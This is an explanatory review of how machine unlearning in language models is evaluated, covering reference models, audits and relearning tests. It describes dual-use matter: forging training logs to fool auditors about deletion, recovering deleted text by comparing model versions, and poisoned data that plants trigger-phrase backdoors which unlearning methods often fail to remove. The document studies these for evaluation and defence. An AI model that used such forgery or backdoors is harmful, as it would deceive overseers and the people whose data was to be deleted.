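In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a Llama model with three billion weights a refusal and two wordings of the same harmful answer for each of 40 prompts, in six different orders. They then unlearned one of the wordings. The other wording, despite having the same meaning, also became less likely only in the two orders where the model had learned the targeted wording first.

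Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: it uses only the forget set, it works without knowing the training history, and it matches the retrained model. Their result does not cover methods that use retain data, such as RMU and circuit breaking, which try to preserve activations on other text. It also does not cover methods that prepare for unlearning during training, such as sharded retraining, or certified procedures that rely on stronger assumptions. Yu and colleagues doubt that using retain data will scale, because the amount a method needs tends to grow with the variety of the data.

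This is a strong argument against local methods, but only a weak one against using retraining as the standard. The four versions of each language model had the same well-defined target, but the methods produced different results for them. Yu and colleagues didn't compare those results with a retrained model, so we don't know which version came closest or how close it came.

### Can anyone check that the data are gone?

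A company could claim to have retrained its model when it hadn't. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that inspecting the model's weights can't show whether the company retrained it, because training with or without the deleted data could have produced the same weights.

Each training step uses the average gradient of a batch of examples. Suppose one batch has two examples that would move a weight by 2 and 6, for an average of 4. Another batch, with examples that would move it by 3 and 5, has the same effect. If someone asks the company to delete the example that contributed the 6, it can rewrite its training log to list the second batch instead, which Thudi and colleagues call forging. The final model doesn't change, and an auditor who repeats the step from the log gets the recorded weights.

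They tested it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For a step that had used the deleted image, they drew many random batches without it and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the recomputed weights differed from the recorded ones by only about 10⁻⁶. Large batches are easier to forge because their averages vary less. The probability that a batch's update lands more than ε from the expected update is at most:

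σ² / (b × ε²)

Here σ² is the total variance of the updates from single examples and b is the batch size, so doubling the batch size halves the limit.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, and that someone outside the company has to audit the procedure. Even methods with a mathematical guarantee need this audit, since the guarantee doesn't hold if the company never ran the method.

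Their argument rules out any definition based on a single set of weights, but the definition with ε and δ compares distributions over models. Thudi and colleagues reply that a forger could match the distribution too, by choosing how often to sample each replacement batch. But a training procedure that picks its batches to imitate the deleted data is no longer the original procedure with some data left out. The definition still works if it also specifies how training samples the data, although an auditor still has to check that the company followed that rule.

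Later work suggests that forging is easier to detect than it first appeared. Repeating a training step on different hardware gives slightly different weights, and a forger needs to pass off the forgery's error as this noise. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the noise and found that existing forgeries often had errors several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who knows the normal size of the noise could reject those forgeries.

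Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, proved under certain assumptions that suitable replacement data are extremely rare. The volume of data points whose gradient is within ε of the target shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d − r)/2), where d is the number of values in a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With d = 10 and r = 2, a tolerance ten times stricter makes the upper limit on this volume 10,000 times smaller. A company could still search for such data deliberately, but Dixit and colleagues expect a statistical test to detect what it finds. Suliman and colleagues' measurements are more direct evidence because they cover forgeries that people have actually made.

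These checks all require a training log, which AI companies rarely show to outsiders. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that would let a company prove it had followed a procedure without revealing the data. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions based on a retrained model "generally not auditable" and replaces the comparison with a test of statistical independence. But it justifies the test by proving that a model that passes and stays useful will be close to the retrained one, so the retrained model is still the target.

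Forging matters most to a regulator who has to trust a company's word about its training data. It is less of a concern for researchers who train both the unlearned model and the reference model, because they know which data they used.

### Someone may have kept the old model

Retraining can also harm the person who asked for deletion. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone with access to both the earlier model and the retrained one can recover deleted text by comparing them. In some tests, this recovered passages about twice as often as using the earlier model alone. The tests included simulated medical records and texts from TOFU, *MUSE* and WMDP. The "exact" unlearning in this study repeated only the fine-tuning stage, and the attacker already knew the beginning of each passage.

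The risk is greatest for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Wu and colleagues want evaluations of unlearning to include attackers who hold an earlier version of the model.

The formal definition doesn't cover an attacker who can compare the old model with the new one. If a company ignored the request, this comparison would reveal nothing new, but the company's current model would still contain the text. The attack therefore can't measure how well a method unlearns. It does show that matching the retrained model perfectly may not be enough to protect privacy, and that a company should consider who has the old model before it releases a new one.

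### When a retrained model still gives the answer

The broadest objection is that people often ask for unlearning because of what a model might produce, and retraining doesn't control that. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between removing data from a model's training and suppressing content in its outputs. It puts "gold standard" in quotation marks because retraining achieves only the first.

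For example, a company might delete every document containing someone's phone number and retrain. The new model has still learned what phone numbers look like and could produce that number. Given a person's address and age, it might also correctly infer something private, such as an illness, from what it learned about similar people, even though that person's records were never in its training data.

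CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which excluded unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the permitted pictures include personal photographs that show the character. Deleting those photographs as well would raise the question of where to stop, since a broad enough filter might also remove other cartoon mice.

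Dangerous knowledge has the same boundary problem. Bogen and colleagues point out that a school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but few people would want a model that knew no school chemistry. A user can also put the missing facts in the prompt, as in the open-book test in *Deep Ignorance*. For security, a model's ability to use such facts may be the problem, but the retraining standard requires an unlearned model to keep that ability.

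The law doesn't consistently require either removal or suppression. If a company used someone's data without consent, retraining without that data might be a sufficient remedy, even if the model could still infer things about the person from other people's data. But in 2019 the European Union's highest court required Google to hide certain search results from users in member states, not necessarily to delete the underlying information. California's privacy regulators treat some inferred facts as personal information, and retraining wouldn't prevent a model from inferring them. Lawyers still disagree about how the European right to erasure applies to trained models.

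In copyright cases, the retrained model might serve as evidence. A company accused of copying an artist could argue that a model trained without the artist's work would have produced a similar picture, so the work didn't cause the output. Bogen and colleagues consider this argument tempting but wrong. Copies or imitations of the work may remain in the data, and two training runs on identical data can give different pictures. Retraining several models would help with the variation between runs, but not with the remaining copies or imitations.

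Suppression also has difficulties, because the company may need to keep, elsewhere in its system, the information it removed from the model. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, and one that blocks a person's details may have to store them. Bogen and colleagues therefore doubt that either approach will give full legal compliance. They recommend that policymakers define reasonable efforts for each purpose and judge whether a developer made them, without expecting perfect results.

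### Two goals with different baselines

Yoon and colleagues accept that a retrained model may answer questions about the forget set from other sources, or invent answers because it lacks the evidence in the deleted data. They argue that neither is a failure of unlearning, which is meant only to remove the influence of particular data. If the retrained model invents an author's birthplace, an unlearned model should be about as likely to invent one. If the birthplace appears in an authorised newspaper article, both models should be able to give it.

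A developer who wants the model to say it doesn't know, or to withhold an answer it could learn from authorised data, has a different goal. Yoon and colleagues would judge that goal against a stated policy about what the model may say. A model could follow the policy without matching the retrained model, and vice versa. Some requests involve both goals, as when a patient wants a record removed from the training data and doesn't want the model to guess about their health.

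This answers most of the examples from Bogen and colleagues, which show that retraining is a poor way to control outputs, because retraining was never meant to do that. A regulator would still have to choose which goal to pursue. For dangerous knowledge, the policy probably deserves more weight, at least where users can't train the model further.

### Abilities that outlast the examples

Output control and removal differ most when a model has learned a general skill from the forget set. Yoon and colleagues call this a derived capability, meaning an ability that comes from the forget set but extends beyond the examples in it. It might be a way of reasoning, a writing style or a habit of using certain tools.

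Their example of worked mathematical solutions that a company used without permission shows what the retraining standard requires. Suppose the original model solves 70% of new problems and a model retrained without the solutions solves 55%. The target for unlearning is then 55%, even though the company would prefer 70%. An unlearned model that refuses every problem from the forget set but still solves 70% of new ones has kept the 15-point benefit of training on the solutions. One that solves only 40% has lost mathematical ability it would have had without them.

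Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that this is often uncomfortable, because the data someone wants removed may have made the model better. They hold that a method designed to keep such a benefit may be useful but isn't unlearning. They recommend detecting the benefit by testing the skill on problems unlike those in the forget set and comparing the result with a reference model's. An ordinary test of whether the model is still useful would count the 70% as a success.

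When the training data has been poisoned, a model retrained without the poisoned examples is also the model the developer wants. Suppose an attacker's examples have taught a model to misbehave whenever it reads a certain phrase. A model retrained without those examples wouldn't have learned to do this from them. Asking the unlearned model to repeat the poisoned examples would reveal little, but a researcher can measure how often the phrase still triggers the misbehaviour. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments across several kinds of attack and model in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove such behaviour, even though the forget set consisted entirely of the poisoned examples.

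## Which reference can a researcher use in practice, and how should the comparison be made?

The best reference depends on whether someone is testing an unlearning method or one particular model. A researcher testing a method can try it on any model, so it makes sense to pick one that already has a good reference. A company that has unlearned something from its own model has to test that model, and no public reference will match its training data.

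Yoon and colleagues ask researchers to name their reference, explain where it came from, and state what it does and doesn't approximate. If full retraining is impossible, they accept a repeat of the fine-tuning stage, a smaller retraining study, or the strongest checkpoint from before the forget set entered training. Repeating fine-tuning helps only with text the model learned at that stage. For text from pretraining, the table ranks the remaining options and three that they don't mention, from best to worst.

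| Reference | What it approximates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained pair with and without inserted text | A model retrained without listed documents | The inserted text is artificial |
| Pretrained pair with and without filtering | A model retrained without a topic | The filter makes errors |
| Small model retrained for the purpose | The same experiment at full size | Results may change with size |
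| Checkpoint from before the forget set | The same model without text that came late | It also lacks everything else the model learned later |
| Original model's score on similar unseen text | A retrained model's score on the forget set | It is only a score, so it can't take a relearning test |

The top two rows swap places if the aim is to remove a topic instead of a list of documents.

### Pairs with and without inserted text

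The closest public match to a retrained model comes from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), a set of language models for studying memorisation. Each standard model is paired with one trained on the same corpus plus known extra texts, including book passages, biographies and test questions. In the largest pair, each model has eight billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens.

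To insert a text, Wei and colleagues placed it between two documents in a training sequence and cut the sequence back to its usual length. The other sequences kept their content and order, so the two models don't differ by the reshuffling that a filter causes. They chose at random how many times each text appeared, from 0 to 256. They had also deleted 7,540 documents that matched the texts they planned to insert. In terms of the definition, the twin is Train(D), the inserted texts are F, and the standard model is very close to Train(R).

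They used the largest pair to test RMU, circuit breaking and SatImp, which weights some tokens more than others. The forget set was half of the texts that had appeared 256 times, and the methods were supposed to leave the other half alone. The target was to match the standard model's score on the forget set and the twin's scores on everything else.

No method reached it. All three moved the model towards the standard model on the forget set, but also damaged its knowledge of the half it should have kept. SatImp came closest. Results were similar when the methods had the other half as retain data, and RMU and circuit breaking did worse. A benchmark that checked only the forget set and some general knowledge could have missed this damage, because some of it was to other biographies and book passages of the same kind.

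The standard model is not quite the right reference here, because it was trained on neither half of the biographies. A model retrained with only the forget set removed would still have learned from the other biographies how such texts are laid out, and it might guess some details better. *Hubble* provides a way to check this. Because the biographies to insert were chosen at random, the twin's score on those left out should be close to a retrained model's score on the forget set.

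Heavily repeated text also makes the gap between the two models unusually large. For passages from little-read books, a membership inference test based on the largest twin's loss scored 0.54 (chance is 0.5) on passages that had appeared once, 0.73 on those that appeared 16 times, and 1.00 on those that appeared 256 times. One patient's record is probably more like a passage that appeared once. On this test, the original model already behaves almost as if it had not been trained on such a passage, so an unlearning method has little to improve.

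Exact copies are also artificial, because real facts about a person appear in many wordings. Wei and colleagues therefore trained more models on reworded biographies. An attacker who knew only a person's name could get more details from the larger of these models than from the matching model trained on exact copies, at least for biographies with many repetitions. Unlearning the reworded biographies would be a more realistic test.

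### Filtered and unfiltered pairs

The best public reference for unlearning a whole topic is a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues offer as a test-bed for unlearning. EleutherAI's model page for *Deep Ignorance Unfiltered* lists 101 checkpoints from pretraining and 11 from annealing, so a researcher could also find out when the unfiltered model acquired its knowledge of the topic.

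No paper from 2026 appears to have applied unlearning to the unfiltered model and measured how closely the result matches a filtered one. O'Brien and colleagues come closest by comparing filtering with circuit breaking, but they wanted to find the stronger safeguard and did not look for the closest match.

A researcher could run the missing experiment by applying for access to the sensitive biology papers that came with WMDP, using them as the forget set, and comparing the unlearned model with the four filtered ones. Those four score within three points of one another on the robust WMDP questions, so an unlearned model that scores within their range would be as close to them on that test as they are to one another. The test questions should come from a source other than these papers, since the papers shaped the filter.

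### A small model retrained for the purpose

Neither set of models covers every forget set. A researcher interested in, say, legal advice or one programming language would have to pretrain a new pair, which is affordable at small sizes. With one billion weights and 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that Glarou and Jaggi used, the rule of thumb for training gives:

6 × 10⁹ × (20 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations

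Training one model on a single H100 at 40% of full speed would take about 84 hours and cost around $170 at $2 an hour. Training five original models and five retrained ones would cost about $1,700, and the researcher could then measure how much each kind varies by chance.

That variation can be large even when the data hardly change. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) taught small and medium-sized open-weight models a set of facts, and made its reference by replaying the same training stream without the forget set. It then rebuilt the reference from independent draws. The 90th-percentile change in loss on individual facts was 0.93 overall and ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 across model families. A change of 0.93 multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.5. A single reference is therefore a poor guide to how an unlearned model should answer a particular question, though averages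 over many questions will be steadier.

The same study found that comparing models on the exact prompts used in training can give a better score to a model that retains knowledge it was meant to unlearn. To avoid this, the study compares models on paraphrases that were not used in training or unlearning.

### When the model has to be your own

A company can use its own earlier checkpoint as the reference if the forget set appeared late in training. Outside researchers can do the same with a few open models. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-2-7B for *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* because both models' corpora and training details are public. Pythia's developers also released the training order, which shows when the model reached a given document.

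If the forget set first appears three-quarters of the way through training, the checkpoint saved just before it also hasn't been trained on the other data in the last quarter. It would do worse than a retrained model on unrelated subjects, and it might do worse on the forget set's topic because it missed later documents that a retrained model would be trained on. The comparison works best when the forget set belongs to a short final stage of training.

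Wei and colleagues found that timing affects memorisation too. They trained six models with one billion weights and inserted the extra texts during only part of each run. The models memorised texts inserted only in the last quarter more strongly than texts spread over the whole run. The tests found no memorisation of texts inserted only in the first quarter. So checkpoints are most useful for the text that models remember best. For early text, the original model may already answer much as a retrained one would, although Wei and colleagues warn that their tests give only a lower limit on what a model has memorised.

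A company without a usable checkpoint can estimate the score a retrained model would get. *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Yao, Chien and colleagues, 2024) calls this "approximate retraining", though it involves no training. The researchers collect new text of the same kind as the forget set, measure how well the original model predicts it, and use that score as the target for the unlearned model on the forget set. They reason that removing a few hundred documents hardly changes a large model, so a retrained model should predict the removed documents about as well as the original predicts documents it wasn't trained on.

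This depends on the two sets being alike apart from whether the model saw them. Researchers often use documents written after the model's training ended as the unseen text, but these also differ in subject and vocabulary. Wei and colleagues recall a membership inference benchmark built from older and newer Wikipedia articles, which could be separated by signs of their date alone. Text in the forget set may also have copies elsewhere in the corpus. A retrained model would still predict a much-copied piece of code well, so the score on unfamiliar code would be too strict a target.

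The reliability of the estimate also depends on the size of the sample. Yao and colleagues worked with Yi-6B, an open-weight model. According to a table in an anonymous draft of *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models*, they compared 500 scientific papers with 6,155 unseen ones, but 100 books with only 50 unseen ones.

*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) uses unseen examples both to carry out unlearning in image classifiers and to judge it. For each batch of images to forget, the method draws unseen images with the same mix of classes, averages the original model's predictions on them, and trains the model to give that average for every image in the batch. When the forget set was a random selection of images, averaging a retrained model's predictions instead gave similar targets. This supports the reasoning behind Yao and colleagues' estimate,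 but text has no ready-made classes to match. A language model developer who tried the same approach should reserve some unseen text for evaluation, so that the model isn't judged against the same text used in the unlearning step.

### A worked comparison

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has an unfiltered model (the original), a filtered model (the reference), and two copies of the original, one unlearned with method A and the other with method B. The test on the removed topic has 1,000 questions with four answer choices each. The relearning test measures how many tokens of text on the topic each model must be trained on before it answers 45% of the questions correctly.

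| | Original | Reference | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic questions | 50% | 30% | 32% | 35% |
| General questions | 60% | 61% | 58% | 60% |
| Tokens to relearn the topic | 0 | 200 million | 10 million | 150 million |

Before running anything, the researcher writes down what the reference approximates (a model retrained without the topic) and what it misses (the filter's errors, and variation between training runs). The topic scores then give a simple measure of success:

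share of the gap closed = (original − unlearned) / (original − reference)

For method A this is (50 − 32) / (50 − 30) = 0.9, and for method B it is 0.75. A value of 1 means the unlearned model has reached the reference's score. If a third method left the model guessing at 25%, its value would be 1.25, so it would have overshot the reference. An output-failure score would rank that method above A and B.

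With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The true difference between method A and the reference could therefore be from about −2 to 6 points, and the share of the gap closed could be from 0.7 to 1.1. Training more references with different seeds would widen these ranges, because they would then include variation between runs. The researcher should also compare the models' answers question by question, because two models can get the same score by answering different questions correctly.

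Yoon and colleagues recommend comparing general ability with the reference too. Here method A scores three points below the reference on general questions, and method B one point below. Yoon and colleagues also recommend testing skills that the forget set may have taught, using tasks that don't resemble the forget set. For a biology topic, these might be problems about an invented organism. If the original model solves more of them than the reference does, an unlearned model's score should fall to the reference's level.

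The relearning test reverses the ranking. Method A's model needs 5% (10 / 200) of the tokens the reference needs, while method B's needs 75%. Method A has mostly hidden the knowledge, although its topic score is nearly perfect. The ideal here is also 100%, and a model that needed 400 million tokens would be too resistant to relearning to match the reference.

The relearning test has to be run on the reference as well, since any model can learn from enough text, as the retrained model did in the arithmetic task of Lee, Foote and colleagues. Each model should be trained at its own best learning rate. Relearning should count as complete when a model reaches a given score on questions, because a model can lower its loss just by learning the style of the text. Training every model on unrelated text is a useful extra check, since any recovery must then come from knowledge already in the weights.

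Researchers sometimes report how far a score rises during relearning, which can mislead when models start from different scores. Suppose one unlearned model goes from 26% to 40% and another from 38% to 45%. The first gains twice as many points but still ends with a lower score. To address this, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) saves each method's model after every pass over the data, attacks every saved version, and compares versions that started from almost the same score.

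Deleting other data as a control would show whether a test responds to the removal of the target data in particular or to any removal at all. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) retrains models without the target data or without other data, then tests whether an evaluator who sees only their outputs or activations can tell the two kinds of deletion apart. A researcher with less computing power could apply method A to an unrelated topic and repeat the test on the original topic.

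The share of the gap closed is easy to misread. As an example, the next table applies the formula to Yao and colleagues' figures for gradient ascent, using their estimate from unseen text as the reference. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so a higher value means worse predictions.

| Forget set | Measure | Original | Reference | Unlearned | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
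| 2,000 code files | Accuracy | 80.65% | 72.91% | 78.19% | 0.32 |
| 2,000 code files | Perplexity | 2.40 | 3.42 | 3.53 | 1.11 |
| 100 books | Accuracy | 55.26% | 50.65% | 52.47% | 0.61 |
| 100 books | Perplexity | 7.62 | 10.11 | 9.64 | 0.81 |
| 500 papers | Accuracy | 69.02% | 68.98% | 68.79% | 5.75 |
| 500 papers | Perplexity | 3.65 | 3.69 | 3.70 | 1.25 |

On the code files, the same unlearned model's accuracy stays well above the reference's, while its perplexity rises past the reference's. A researcher who reported only perplexity would have called this a near-perfect match. Gradient ascent may have made a minority of tokens extremely unlikely, which would raise the average loss a lot but change few of the model's top choices.

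The ratio of 5.75 for the scientific papers is almost meaningless because the original and the reference differ by only 0.04 percentage points, so a tiny change in the unlearned model produces a large ratio. When the gap between the original and the reference is no larger than the variation between training runs, the researcher should report the three scores and leave out the ratio.

### Do results from small models hold for larger ones?

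The models in the public pairs have between one and eight billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports no known earlier systematic study of how model size affects unlearning. It fits scaling laws, formulas that predict results from size, to two unlearning methods on Qwen2.5 models. But it uses TOFU, so the laws describe the unlearning of facts learned in fine-tuning.

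In Rathi and Radford's pretraining experiments, the compute slowdown from filtering grew with model size. By that measure, larger models differ more from their references, so an unlearning method has to change them more to match.

In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the gap looks constant. Their filtered models' extra loss on medical answers stayed between 1.24 and 1.39 at all four sizes, from 113 million to about one billion weights. The two findings are compatible, because larger models need much more compute for each further drop in loss, so the same gap in loss corresponds to more compute. Whether the gap grows with size therefore depends on the measure.

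Whether resistance to relearning grows with model size depends on the method. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, RMU added little to the resistance of filtered models at any size, so it is unlikely to become hard to undo at seven billion weights. The results for suppression during pretraining are harder to extend to that size. Relearning after suppression took about 3 times as many tokens as after filtering in the smallest model, and about 20 times as many in the largest. At seven billion weights, this ratio would reach about 64 if it kept growing as it did between the two largest models, or about 106 if it grew at the average rate over all four sizes. Glarou and Jaggi also used weaker suppression in the largest model, so neither projection is reliable.

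A larger corpus can offset the effect of a larger model on memorisation. Wei and colleagues found that their models with eight billion weights memorised texts after fewer repetitions than those with one billion, but that training on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion weakened memorisation of the same texts. A text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus seems to matter most. A passage that appears 256 times in 500 billion tokens is as frequent as one that appears 7,680 times in 15 trillion, roughly the size of Llama 3's training corpus. Unlearning results for such passages therefore probably apply better to famous quotations in a frontier model than to private records.

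A method's failure on small models is better evidence about large models than its success, particularly if it does no better as size increases. A company that can't afford a full-size reference could test its method on at least three smaller sizes. It could then check whether two results hold steady across them: the share of the gap between the original model and the reference that the method closes, and the number of tokens the unlearned model needs to relearn the material, as a share of the number the reference needs. *Hubble* already has matched pairs at two model sizes and two corpus sizes, so researchers could vary one while holding the other fixed. Wei and colleagues ran their unlearning benchmark only on the largest pair.
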